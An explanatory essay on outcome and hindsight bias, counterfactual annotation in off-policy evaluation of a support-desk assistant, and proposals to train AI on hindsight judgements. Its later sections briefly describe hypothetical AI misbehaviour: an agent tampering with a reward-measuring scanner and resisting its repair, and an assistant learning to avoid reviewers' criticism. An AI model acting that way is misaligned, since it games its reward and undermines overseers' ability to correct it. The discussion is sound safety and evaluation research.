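Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when one knows the odds. In Baron and Hershey's five studies, undergraduates read about medical decisions and gambles and learned the results. They rated the thinking behind each decision, the competence of the person who made it, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but still gave better ratings when the result was good.

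The first of those studies had only 20 participants, each of whom rated decisions with both good and bad results. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 people recruited online, and outcomes again affected the ratings. This time each participant saw only one kind of result, so the effect doesn't depend on people comparing the two.

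Professionals judging their own field are also swayed by the outcome. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review the cases. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. Nothing else in the notes had changed, though a reviewer might argue that a worse injury suggests a mistake the notes left out. A shift of that size could decide a malpractice claim.

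Football provides a test outside the laboratory, where the evaluators have money at stake. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared shots that bounced in off the goalpost with shots from similar places on the pitch that bounced out. The study covered more than 13,000 such shots, according to The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*. According to UTS (2019), Page's university, players who scored off the post performed no better on average than those who didn't, but they got significantly more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. The goal helped most when it was critical to the match or the player was not yet established.

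A coach might give a scorer more playing time because scoring builds confidence, and a journalist might feel that a rating should reflect the score, but neither reason makes the shot better. The playing time result is more worrying for an evaluator of AI agents, because it means that luck affected who got the next opportunity.

Lucky results may also benefit some people more than others. *Skin Tone Penalties* (Woo-Mora and Kamel, 2026) compared narrowly scored goals with narrow misses and found that a goal raised light-skinned players' post-match ratings significantly more. If outcome bias depends on who is being judged, as it seems to here, averaging over many lucky and unlucky cases would not make the ratings fair.

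### Which alternative comes to mind

People have to think of an alternative before they can judge it. Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1982 that people do this by running a quick mental simulation, and that they treat whatever is easy to imagine as something that nearly happened. They called this the simulation heuristic. In their best-known example, two men are caught in the same traffic jam and reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Almost everyone expects the second man to be more upset, although both made the same decision, arrived equally late and missed their flights.

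Kahneman and Miller's norm theory (1986) explains what people tend to change in these simulations. An event brings to mind what normally happens instead, so it is easier to imagine an alternative to an unusual event than to a routine one. If someone has an accident after taking an unfamiliar road home, people think "if only he had gone the usual way". They are less likely to wish he had taken a different road if the accident happened on his usual one. Kutschera and Feldman, in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, replicated three classic experiments on this effect with 684 participants.

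This tendency can reverse a comparison even if every judgement is correct. The support assistant usually answers easy tickets, so escalating one is unusual. Suppose reviewers of the original log ask "what if it had done the other thing?" for every failed escalation but only one in five failed answers.

| Easy tickets | Failed | Questioned by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered (450) | 45 (10%) | 9 (2%) |
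| Escalated (50) | 2 (4%) | 2 (4%) |

Answering fails two and a half times as often as escalating, but people question escalations twice as often as answers. An assistant that learned to avoid criticism would stop escalating easy tickets, and the desk would lose the random variation that off-policy evaluation needs.

People also tend to change things that somebody controlled in their imagined alternatives. After a failed ticket, they more readily imagine the assistant choosing differently than the customer describing the problem properly or the billing software having no bug. They then blame the assistant for failures that none of its choices would have prevented.

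People often find it easier to mentally undo an action than an omission, and they tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by failing to act. Experiments have had mixed results on whether they also regret actions more. A reviewer who judges actions more harshly will notice an assistant that issues a wrong refund but may overlook one that leaves a ticket open until the customer gives up.

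The desk can prevent much of this by choosing the alternatives before anyone reads a case. It could give reviewers a random sample of tickets, including successes, with a list of the actions available at the time, and ask them to estimate the result of each action. Reviewers would have to consider alternatives that don't come to mind easily, such as asking the customer for a screenshot.

### Following rules and knowing the world

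When nothing biases people's answers, their accuracy depends on whether they can follow the steps of a counterfactual argument and whether they know how the relevant part of the world works.

People with the right training can follow the steps very well. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions in which made-up events with nonsense names cause one another according to stated rules. A simple example would be "X causes V, and V causes Y. Would Y occur without X?" Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference answered 200 of the questions in four hours and averaged 97.75% correct.

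People evaluating real decisions rarely have rules for working out what would have happened otherwise. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 real policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had estimated, and asked what would have happened without them. For example, some Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness went up, so the correct answer is that there would have been less lateness without the fines. Three annotators with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine got 26, 25 and 25 of the 40 right, or 63% to 65%. The economist rated their familiarity with the field at 5 out of 5 and the medical annotator rated theirs at 2, but the economist got only one more answer right.

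Even this score may overstate how much the annotators knew. Of the 40 questions, 14 required a yes or no, and He's list of answers gives "no" for all of them. The other 26 offered "increase", "decrease" or "no significant change", and the third option was never correct. Someone who always answered "no" to the first kind and chose at random between "increase" and "decrease" for the second would average 27 right. The annotators didn't know about these patterns, so this doesn't prove that they knew nothing. But the test had too few people and cases to show how well an expert would judge policies in general, let alone how well a support manager would judge tickets.

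Evidence from forecasting is also discouraging. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes a study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as wars and economic growth. He found that the experts were overconfident, struggled to beat simple statistical models, showed hindsight bias, and reasoned about counterfactuals in self-serving ways. For instance, an expert whose forecast failed could insist that it had nearly come true. People asked what would have happened if they had decided differently may be tempted to make the same excuse.

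The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme called *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* to test ways of answering questions about how history would have gone if someone had acted differently. Hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, which, unlike history, can be run again with one action changed. IARPA claims that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly. Its summary gives no accuracy figures and doesn't name the techniques that worked, so the claim doesn't show how far to trust a trained analyst.

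### Language models as judges

A company that can't afford human reviewers might ask a language model to judge the alternatives. Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and most scored about 50% when asked directly, no better than guessing. GPT-4o's score rose from 53% to 89% when the researchers instructed it to extract the causal rules, work out what the known facts implied, make the change, trace its effects and check the result. So poor answers to a plain question are weak evidence that a model can't do the reasoning.

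He tested four newer models on the policy questions in May 2026, with ten attempts at each question under each of five prompts. Only the figures for the 26 questions with three options are useful, since a model could get all the others right by always saying "no".

| Model | Correct, all 40 questions | Correct, 26 three-option questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 70% |
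| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68% | 52% |

All four models did better overall than the human annotators. However, He chose studies prominent enough to be in the models' training data, so the scores could reflect recall of published results. He found no link between a study's citation count and how often the models got it right, which counts against simple recall, but 40 famous studies are a poor sample for testing this. Recall wouldn't help with ticket B, because nobody has published a study of it.

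He argues that the models fail when the truth contradicts intuition. The results fit that explanation less well than the paper's title suggests, because on the three-option questions the models got 68% of the obvious cases right and 69% of the counter-intuitive ones. The wording of the questions may have caused some of the errors. If a tobacco programme reduced smoking, the correct answer is "increase", because the question is what would have happened without the programme. A model that answers "decrease" has the programme's effect right but still gets an easy case wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy on the three-option questions from 72% to 93%, as one would expect if many of the errors were slips of this kind.

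The models were also easy to influence. When the prompt mentioned analysts who believed the policy had made no difference, accuracy on the same questions fell to 34%. A model that reviews an AI agent's work could be misled in the same way if the transcript includes the agent's claim that nothing would have helped.

A harder test uses events that no model can have read about. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) copied saved games of Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. They changed one thing, either switching a civilisation to a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the game continue. Nine models forecast the results from a written report, with and without being told about the change. Being told about the change moved each model's forecasts slightly closer, on average, to what happened in the changed game.

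A follow-up with Claude Opus 4.5 is less encouraging. Lee and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. The model scored 0.169 on its ordinary forecasts and 0.165 when they added a condition that changed nothing. Its score was 0.360 with the switch to a republic, so it reacted to the change but predicted the consequences badly. That is hard to reconcile with the small gains in the main test, and the researchers describe these runs as demonstrations. They also scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so chance affects the scores. Their human pilot, with ten people, covered only ordinary forecasts, so it can't show whether people would do better at the counterfactual ones.

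None of these tests checks a model for outcome bias. An evaluator can do that by copying the anaesthetists' experiment. The evaluator would give the model the same ticket and the same decision with two different endings, in separate conversations, and see whether its rating of the decision changes.

### What outcomes can teach

A change of mind after an outcome is not always a mistake, because a new result can properly change an estimate of the odds, as it did for the gamble with only ten earlier results. Fischhoff and Beyth accept this, but believe that in real life people more often just feel less surprised than they should.

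Hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) follows up a 2023 study in which people estimated values for objects and later learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. Their memories of their own estimates moved towards the truth, and their estimates for new objects improved. They had learned about the subject and couldn't fully separate their new knowledge from what they had thought before.

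Outcomes also carry information about whoever made the decision. Suppose the desk has installed one of two assistants, each equally likely, and doesn't know which. The good one solves 60% of its tickets and the bad one 40%. After one failure, the chance that it has the bad one is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%

up from 50%. After 14 failures in 20 comparable tickets, it is about 96%. A manager who judges by results is therefore doing something sensible if there are many cases and they are about equally difficult. The trouble comes from reading too much into one case, and people do tend to. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, report that people put success and failure down to skill or effort too readily and underestimate luck.

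A bad result can also prompt someone to reread the answer and find that it quoted the wrong invoice. The desk can check whether this mistake was visible beforehand by asking a second reviewer, who doesn't know how the ticket ended, if the answer quoted the right invoice.

### Remedies

Simply warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to work. LessWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had decided not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge for blockages that could cause a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought it should have taken the precaution. Of those who also knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. When people were also explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, the figure was 56%.

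Asking for two separate estimates looks more promising. In one experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome estimated its probability first in hindsight and then as if looking ahead. Their average estimate fell from 58.9% to 49.2%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Giving both numbers may have made it clear that the questions were different. But people could also infer from the second question that their answer should be lower, and an average can be right even when many of the individual estimates are wrong. The method takes a reviewer only a few seconds, but it needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

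Hiding the outcome is the most dependable way to keep it from influencing a reviewer's judgment of whether a choice was reasonable. The reviewer should see the ticket exactly as the assistant saw it. If the desk sends only failures for review, the reviewer can guess the outcome anyway, so the sample should include successes. For a claim about what would have happened to one customer, however, the outcome is evidence. For ticket B, knowing that the answer failed changed the estimate of a specialist's chance of success from 60% to somewhere between one third and 100%. The reviewer can record one estimate before seeing the outcome and another afterward.

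If people record their forecasts and reasons before a decision, they don't have to rely on memory afterwards. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which 119 people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow, and later tried to recall their estimates. It concludes that events generally seem less surprising afterwards than people's earlier estimates imply they should. A written record may not change how inevitable the outcome feels, however. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* treats memory, inevitability and foreseeability as separate effects that can occur without one another.

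The support assistant could save its estimated chance of success for each action before it chooses one. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that answering will solve a ticket, and it answers 100 such tickets. If its estimates are accurate, about 40 should be solved. The log can't be used to check its estimates for the actions it didn't take, unless it sometimes takes those actions at random.

People can also consider the opposite by explaining how the case might have ended differently. In 1988, Arkes and colleagues found that neuropsychologists showed less hindsight bias about a diagnosis after listing a reason each possible diagnosis might have been correct. But asking for too many alternatives can increase the bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently saw the real outcome as more inevitable, apparently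 because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that other outcomes had been unlikely. One or two plausible alternatives are probably enough.

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. The two doctoral students each got between four and five of the 200 questions wrong on average, and they disagreed on about ten. They were therefore almost never wrong on the same question, and comparing their answers would have exposed nearly every mistake. Repeated attempts by the same language model help much less. When He took the majority answer from ten attempts, accuracy rose only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models usually made the same mistake each time.

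The same limit applies to people who all know the outcome. Suppose individual estimates vary by about 20 points around their average, and knowing the outcome raises that average by 10.8 points. Averaging 25 such estimates reduces the random error to 20 / √25 = 4 points but leaves the 10.8-point shift, so the typical error is √(4² + 10.8²) ≈ 11.5 points. Three judges who don't know the outcome would have about the same typical error, 20 / √3 ≈ 11.5 points.

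## Combining human estimates with recorded outcomes

A counterfactual annotation is a person's or a language model's estimate of the outcome an untried action would have had in a recorded case. These estimates may be the only source of information about an action the assistant rarely took, but they can be wrong by ten points or more, even when reviewers don't know how the case ended. The evaluator therefore has to decide how much weight to give them relative to recorded outcomes.

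### Why annotations are not extra records

Suppose reviewers read the 400 hard tickets that the assistant escalated in the original log and judge whether a direct answer would have solved each one. Suppose they are right on average, so they mark 160 (40%) as solved. The manager wants to know the value of "always answer", which is 0.65.

The obvious approach is to add the 400 annotations to the log, as if the assistant had answered 400 more hard tickets. The log would then have 1,400 records, 900 of them hard, and 500 of those 900 would count as answered. Weighting gives

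(405 / 0.9 + 200 / 0.556) / 1,400 = 0.58

The reviewers were right on average, yet the estimate is seven points too low. Hard tickets now make up 64% of the log instead of half.

Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, point out this problem and solve it. They give every case a total weight of 1, which the evaluator divides between the recorded outcome and any annotations. In the ticket example, each of the 400 annotated tickets could put half of its weight on the real result of escalating and half on the guess about answering. The 100 hard tickets that the assistant answered have no annotation, so their full weight stays on the recorded outcome. On average, answering receives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of a hard ticket's weight, which replaces the propensity. The hard tickets then contribute (40 + 160 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 200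 and the easy ones 450, which gives the correct 0.65.

The general formula is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ wᵢ(a) × [π(a|xᵢ) / μ⁺(a|xᵢ)] × cᵢ(a)

where cᵢ(a) is the recorded reward for the action taken and the annotation for any other action, wᵢ(a) is the weight on that action, and μ⁺(a|xᵢ) is the average weight that action a receives in that context. If reviewers annotate every untried action and all the weights are equal, the propensities drop out. The estimate for "always answer" is then the average over all tickets of the real result where the assistant answered and the guess where it didn't. Tang and Wiens prove that this version never has a higher variance than plain weighting, provided the annotations are right on average and exactly as noisy as real outcomes.

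They tested the method on sequences of decisions in a sepsis simulator, using 50 datasets of 1,000 simulated patients. Total rewards ranged from −1 to 1. The last column shows how well each method ranked a set of treatment policies, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Typical error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision weighting without annotations | 0.113 | 0.60 |
| Perfect annotations added as extra records | 0.128 | 0.09 |
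| Perfect annotations, reweighted | 0.013 | 0.995 |
| Annotations that assume the old policy continues, reweighted | 0.070 | 0.96 |
| The same annotations after a correction | 0.028 | 0.98 |

The fourth row reflects a difficulty that arises only in sequences of decisions. The annotation has to cover everything that follows the untried action, assuming that the target policy makes the later decisions. A doctor is more likely to imagine ordinary care. Likewise, a reviewer who assumes the assistant's usual follow-up would say that answering first solves 50% of hard tickets, when it would solve 70% under a policy that escalates every failure. Tang and Wiens estimate this difference from a model fitted to the log and adjust each annotation by it. According to their slides, the method had an error of 0.029 with noisy annotations and 0.067 when some were missing.

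The simulator generated the annotations in these experiments, and no people took part. The results therefore show how the method performs with annotations of a given quality, but not whether doctors can provide annotations that good.

Reweighting also does little to correct annotators' errors. If the reviewers mark 60% of the escalated hard tickets as solvable by a direct answer, the hard tickets contribute (40 + 240 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 267 and the estimate rises to 0.72. Annotations carry two-thirds of the weight on answering hard tickets, so two-thirds of the reviewers' 20-point error remains in the estimated success rate for those tickets.

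### Annotations in the reward model only

A doubly robust estimate is the reward model's average prediction plus a correction based on the model's errors. *CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares using annotations to fit the reward model, to calculate the correction, or to do both. It proves that using them only to fit the reward model gives an unbiased estimate even when the annotations are wrong, as long as the propensities are right and the logging policy sometimes took each action the target policy would take. The other two methods have the same bias as reweighting.

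A doubly robust estimate that uses annotations only in the reward model is unbiased if the propensities are right, because the correction cancels the model's errors on average, however large they are. Even absurd annotations would therefore not bias the estimate. But if the evaluator also uses annotations in the correction, guesses replace some of the real outcomes needed to detect the model's errors.

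If the reviewers say 60% instead of 40%, a reward model that pools the 100 real answers to hard tickets with the 400 annotations predicts that "always answer" will succeed on (40 + 240) / 500 = 56% of hard tickets.

| Annotations used in | Model's average | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 0.73 | −0.08 | 0.65 |
| Correction only | 0.65 | +0.07 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.72 |

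In the first row, the model predicts that the assistant solved 56 of the 100 hard tickets it answered, but the assistant solved 40. Each of the 16 extra predicted successes has a weight of 5, so the correction subtracts 16 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.08.

Wrong annotations still make the estimate less precise, because a worse model makes it depend more on the noisy correction. In this example the standard error rises only slightly, from about 0.027 to 0.028. Accurate annotations would not have helped much either, since the log already has 100 hard tickets that the assistant answered.

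Mandyam and colleagues first tested the three versions on simulated data. In a simulator of phone messages that encourage people to walk more, systematic errors in the annotations did much more damage than random noise, and the version that used annotations only in the reward model was the least affected. That version also did well in a one-step sepsis simulator when the reward model was badly specified. There, it performed nearly as well as the best method someone could choose if they knew how good the annotations were.

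Their most realistic test used hospital records from Boston. Doctors give potassium through a drip to patients whose level is too low, with smaller doses for those with kidney disease. The logging policy was how doctors dosed patients without kidney disease, and the target policy was how they dosed patients with it. The reward was 1 if the patient's potassium was in the normal range two hours after the dose. The researchers gave a patient's details to OpenAI's language model o1, which predicted the potassium level after a dose the patient hadn't received, and they converted that prediction into a reward.

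With 100 of these annotations, the reward-model-only version had the lowest error of all the methods tested, including those without annotations, and reweighting had the highest. With more annotations, the error of the reward-model-only version fell and then levelled off, while the other two versions' errors stayed high.

This is good evidence about where to put imperfect annotations, but the test has two weaknesses. Mandyam and colleagues had to estimate the propensities, and they acknowledge that wrong propensities bias all three versions. They also measured error against the real results of patients with kidney disease, who remove potassium more slowly and may respond differently to the same dose. Some of the measured error may therefore come from differences between the two groups of patients.

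### When nobody ever tried the action

For an action the logging policy never took, there is nothing to correct the annotations with. If the assistant had never answered a hard ticket directly and experts guessed that it would solve 60% of them, every method in this section would estimate the value of "always answer" as

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75

The true value is 0.65. The experts' 20-point error on hard tickets causes a 10-point error in the estimate, because hard tickets are half of the total. A longer log of the same kind would not remove this error, nor would more experts with the same bias.

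The experts' guess may still be useful if the evaluator reports it as a guess, next to the worst-case bounds of 0.45 and 0.95. An evaluator who is confident that the guess is within 20 percentage points of the truth can narrow the range to 0.65 to 0.85. "Always escalate" scores 0.78, which is inside that range, so either policy could be better. Escalating comes out ahead if the experts' guess of 60% is used, but answering would have come out ahead if they had guessed 67%.

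If the assistant does sometimes answer hard tickets, but none of those answers are in the half of the log used to fit the reward model, the model has to use a default prediction for them. An annotation replaces that default, and the other half of the log can still correct the annotators' error.

### When a guess is worth buying

Expert time costs money, and even free annotations can make an estimate less precise. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose which annotations to buy. The method uses annotations only in the reward model, so an annotation's value depends on how much it reduces the variance of the final estimate.

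For one action in one context, let p be the propensity, n the number of real outcomes available for fitting the model, and σ² the variance of those outcomes. Let ε be the annotator's bias and Δ the amount by which the variance of the annotations exceeds σ². The first annotation does no harm if

ε² ≤ (1 − p) × [(n + 1)σ² / n − Δ]

Suppose p is 0.1, σ² is 0.24 (the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 40% success rate) and Δ is 0. With 5 real outcomes, the first annotation passes this test if the annotator's bias is below about 0.51, and with 50, the limit is about 0.47. Almost any annotator would qualify, because one annotation hardly changes an average that includes several real outcomes.

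The effect of buying more depends on two comparisons. One is whether Δ is greater than σ². The other is whether ε² is greater than (1 − p)(σ² + Δ) / 2n, which is the bias limit in this table:

| | Bias below the limit | Bias above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Δ less than σ² | Every further annotation helps | Annotations help up to a certain number, after which each one makes things worse |
| Δ greater than σ² | The first few hurt, and a large batch helps only if ε² is below (1 − p)σ² / n | Every annotation hurts |

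Annotators need to be less biased when the desk already has more real observations of an action. With the same numbers as before, further annotations keep helping up to a bias of about 0.15 if there are 5 real observations, but only up to about 0.05 if there are 50.

Reviewers who say 60% when the truth is 40% have a bias of 0.20, which is above both limits. With 5 real outcomes, the desk should buy six of their annotations, which would reduce the variance that the rule measures by about 27%. With 50 real outcomes, it should buy three, which would reduce that variance by less than 3%. In that second case, seven or more would be worse than none, and a very large number would make the variance about nine times as high as it is without annotations.

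These examples assume that a reviewer gives a yes-or-no verdict that varies as much as a real outcome. The desk could ask for a percentage instead. In the extreme case where reviewers with the same bias give the same percentage every time, adding five annotations to five real outcomes would reduce the variance by about half.

All of this follows what Xiang and colleagues call a local rule, which treats each action separately and ignores links between actions in the same context. Those links matter because the model's errors on different actions can partly offset each other in the final estimate. Including the links hardly changes the two limits of 0.15 and 0.05 for a policy that always takes the action in question, but it can matter more when the target policy divides its choices among several actions.

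The researchers developed an algorithm that accounts for the links, the annotators' different prices and a fixed budget together. It starts from one way of spending the budget and repeatedly looks for a better one. It can also combine annotators with opposite biases. In a synthetic clinical problem with four kinds of annotator, the annotations it chose reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% compared with no annotations. The reduction was 10.77% in an education problem based on 6.1 million records from the tutoring system ASSISTments, with three language models as the annotators.

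Mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of records used for the final estimate, so these gains are equivalent to having about 26% and 12% more records. If the desk can get that many more tickets cheaply, it doesn't need annotators. The algorithm itself adds little, because simply buying whichever annotation helps most at each step would have reduced the error by about 20.4% in the clinical problem, and buying whichever helps most per dollar would have reduced it by 10.6% in the education problem.

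The two headline figures also depend on the evaluator knowing each annotator's bias and noise. When the researchers estimated these from a pilot study, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. But the pilot used 20 real outcomes for every combination of context and action. In the clinical problem that is 10,000 outcomes, ten times as many as the experiment used to fit the reward model. An evaluator with that many real outcomes could use them to fit the model directly and might not need annotations.

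### A procedure for the support desk

A smaller pilot is more realistic if the desk groups similar tickets and measures each annotator's bias once per group.

1. Select tickets for which the outcome is known, such as the 100 hard tickets that the assistant answered. Hide the outcomes and ask each annotator for the chance that a direct answer would solve the problem.
2. Subtract the share that the assistant solved from the annotator's average estimate. An annotator who averages 60% on tickets with a 40% success rate has an estimated bias of 0.20.
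3. Spend the budget where the target policy often takes an action that the log rarely contains, and use the bias limits to decide when to stop.
4. Use the annotations only to fit the reward model, and correct the model with real outcomes that played no part in fitting it.
5. Report the estimate with and without annotations.

The pilot should include as many tickets as the desk can manage. With 100 tickets, chance variation in the outcomes alone gives the estimated bias a standard error of about 0.05. With 20 tickets, the standard error is about 0.11, which is too large to tell whether an annotator's bias is below a limit of 0.05. Annotators don't need to know which policy is being evaluated, and Tang and Wiens note that not telling them reduces the risk that they will favour that policy.

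Subtracting the measured bias from every later annotation works if the annotator makes the same error on the new tickets, which is most plausible when those tickets resemble the ones in the pilot. For an action nobody has tried, the pilot has to use a different action or a different kind of ticket. The experts who guess 60% might turn out to be 20 points too optimistic about easy tickets, and subtracting that would bring the estimate for "always answer" from 0.75 down to the correct 0.65. But they might be accurate about easy tickets and too optimistic only about hard ones, and nobody could tell this from the log.

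Reporting the estimates with and without annotations also helps catch errors. If the log has support for every action the target policy would take, both estimates measure the same value, so a gap much larger than their standard errors suggests an error in the propensities or the calculation. Without that support, the gap mostly reflects the annotators' opinion. If the assistant had never answered a hard ticket, the desk would report a range of 0.45 to 0.95 without annotations and an estimate of 0.75 with them, and add that the estimate depends entirely on the experts' guess for half of all tickets.

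## Training an AI on hindsight judgements of the best action

An evaluator can use people's judgements to estimate how good a policy is, but a developer could also train an AI on them directly. One proposal is to build a model that answers questions, ask it for the best action whenever an agent has to act, and have the agent take that action. Because the model learns from human answers, its answer should be the action that people will consider best in hindsight.

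Training an AI on hindsight judgements is meant to avoid reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The reward is only a measurement of what people want, and a capable agent may learn to raise the measurement without doing what they want. For example, an agent rewarded for the readings of a brain scanner that measures happiness could tamper with the scanner. It would then have a reason to resist anyone who tried to repair the scanner.

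Under the proposal, developers first train a model to predict the next word in human text. They then train it on general questions and answers, including questions about the future whose answers become known later. When the agent has to act, they describe the situation and the operator's values to the model in ordinary language. As the agent gains experience, a person or an earlier version of the model judges in hindsight which actions were best, and developers add these judgements to the training data.

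The safety argument is that such a model only predicts. Training adjusts it to match recorded answers and never rewards it for changing the world to fit its answers. Mistakes in the data should therefore make it less capable rather than give it harmful goals. The argument also assumes that what people will consider best in hindsight is close to what is actually best, and that following their later judgement is at least as safe as letting them decide for themselves.

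### Approval-directed agents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed something similar in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually have to rate most actions, so the imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight.

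Arthur can only choose as well as Hugh can judge. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur knows of better ones. In return, mistakes in the set-up should do less damage. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would probably become a careless assistant rather than one that works against Hugh.

Hugh's ratings can also express how much better one action is than another, which a verdict naming only the best action can't do.

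### How often an action is best, and how good it is

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces a new gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 60 with probability 0.2. The safe option still pays 2.

| | Gamble would win (0.8) | Gamble would lose (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble pays | 10 | −60 | −4 |
| Safe option pays | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Better in hindsight | Gamble | Safe option | |

Someone who judges in hindsight which option turned out better in each case will choose the gamble 80% of the time. A model that predicts these verdicts as accurately as possible will therefore always answer "gamble". Over 100 cases, it will predict about 80 verdicts correctly, but following its answers will lose an average total of 400, while playing safe would have earned 200.

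These verdicts leave out the size of the difference. Suppose the gamble beats the safe option by g with probability p, and otherwise falls short of it by h. Hindsight verdicts usually favour the gamble when p is above one half, but its expected value is higher only when

p × g > (1 − p) × h

Here g is 8 and h is 62, so the comparison is 6.4 against 12.4 and the agent should play safe. If g and h were equal, the two rules would always agree. So the claim of a small gap is reasonable when both sides have similar stakes, as with two ways of wording a reply. It fails when an action usually works slightly better but occasionally does great damage. The hindsight verdicts would be the same if the gamble lost 6 million instead of 60.

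A better-informed model would make fewer of these mistakes. If it could tell in advance which gambles would win, the predicted verdict would match the best choice. But with these payoffs, gambling is worthwhile only when the chance of winning is above 89%, and a model that predicts the most likely verdict will gamble whenever that chance is above 50%.

This undermines the argument that following hindsight verdicts is as safe as letting people decide. People choosing in advance might well refuse the gamble because they could lose 60. The model would take it, even though it has no goals of its own and predicts their later verdicts correctly.

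Arbital illustrates the same problem with a bridge that Arthur thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether it will collapse. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across.

One remedy is for Hugh to give the high rating to the action that was best given what Arthur knew. The other is for him to rate each action by how good or bad its result is, so that driving onto an unsafe bridge gets a terrible rating and unnecessary caution gets only a small penalty.

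Hugh could rate losing 60 on the gamble as 0 and winning 10 as 1. On that scale the safe option is worth 62 / 70, or 0.89, and the gamble averages 0.80, so Arthur would choose the safe option. This result depends on people rating outcomes in proportion to the stakes. On a five-star scale, they might give a win five stars, the safe option three and a loss one, because one is the lowest rating available. The gamble would then average 4.2 stars, and Arthur would choose it.

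Collecting more verdicts doesn't help if they only rank outcomes. Knox and colleagues prove this with a safe option that pays 0 and a risky one that wins half the time and otherwise loses 10. The risky option is better if a win pays 11, for an average of 0.5, but worse if a win pays 9, for an average of −0.5. In both cases, people who compare outcomes without error will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss third, so even an infinite number of comparisons can't reveal which action is better. If people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close, their mistakes carry some information about the size of the difference, but the developer needs to know how the error rate depends on it.

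### What the judges would have to know

The proposal addresses the gamble by defining the best action as the one with the highest expected utility, given what the model would know after thinking for as long as the situation allows. By this definition, playing safe is the best action whether or not the gamble would have won. The judges should therefore look for low decision regret rather than low outcome regret.

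The reply works only if reviewers apply the definition. They have to set aside the result, work out the odds at the time of the decision and include losses that could have happened but didn't. They also need the information the model had. If the model has learned from thousands of tickets that a certain phrase means an account has been hacked, a reviewer who doesn't know this may mistake a good escalation for a waste of a specialist's time. The reviewer needs to know only how likely the specialist was to succeed, given the same evidence, not whether the specialist would have succeeded.

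Even small errors about the odds can change the verdict. If learning the outcome doubled the odds a judge gave it, as it roughly did in Fischhoff's experiments, a judge who saw the gamble win would put its chance of winning at 89% instead of 80%. Its expected value would then appear to be

0.889 × 10 − 0.111 × 60 = 2.2

which is slightly better than the safe option. A judge who saw it lose would put the chance of winning at 67% and condemn the choice. Judges who sincerely applied the right definition would therefore still favour the gamble 80% of the time.

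### Do people judge by regret?

There is some evidence that people look beyond immediate rewards. When developers learn a reward function from human comparisons, they usually assume that people prefer whichever stretch of behaviour earned more reward in total. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead prefer the stretch with lower regret. If two stretches have regrets R₁ and R₂, the probability that someone prefers the first is

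1 / (1 + e^(R₁ − R₂))

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both earn −2, so a model based on total reward predicts no preference between them. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4 because the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. A model based on regret therefore predicts that people will prefer the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

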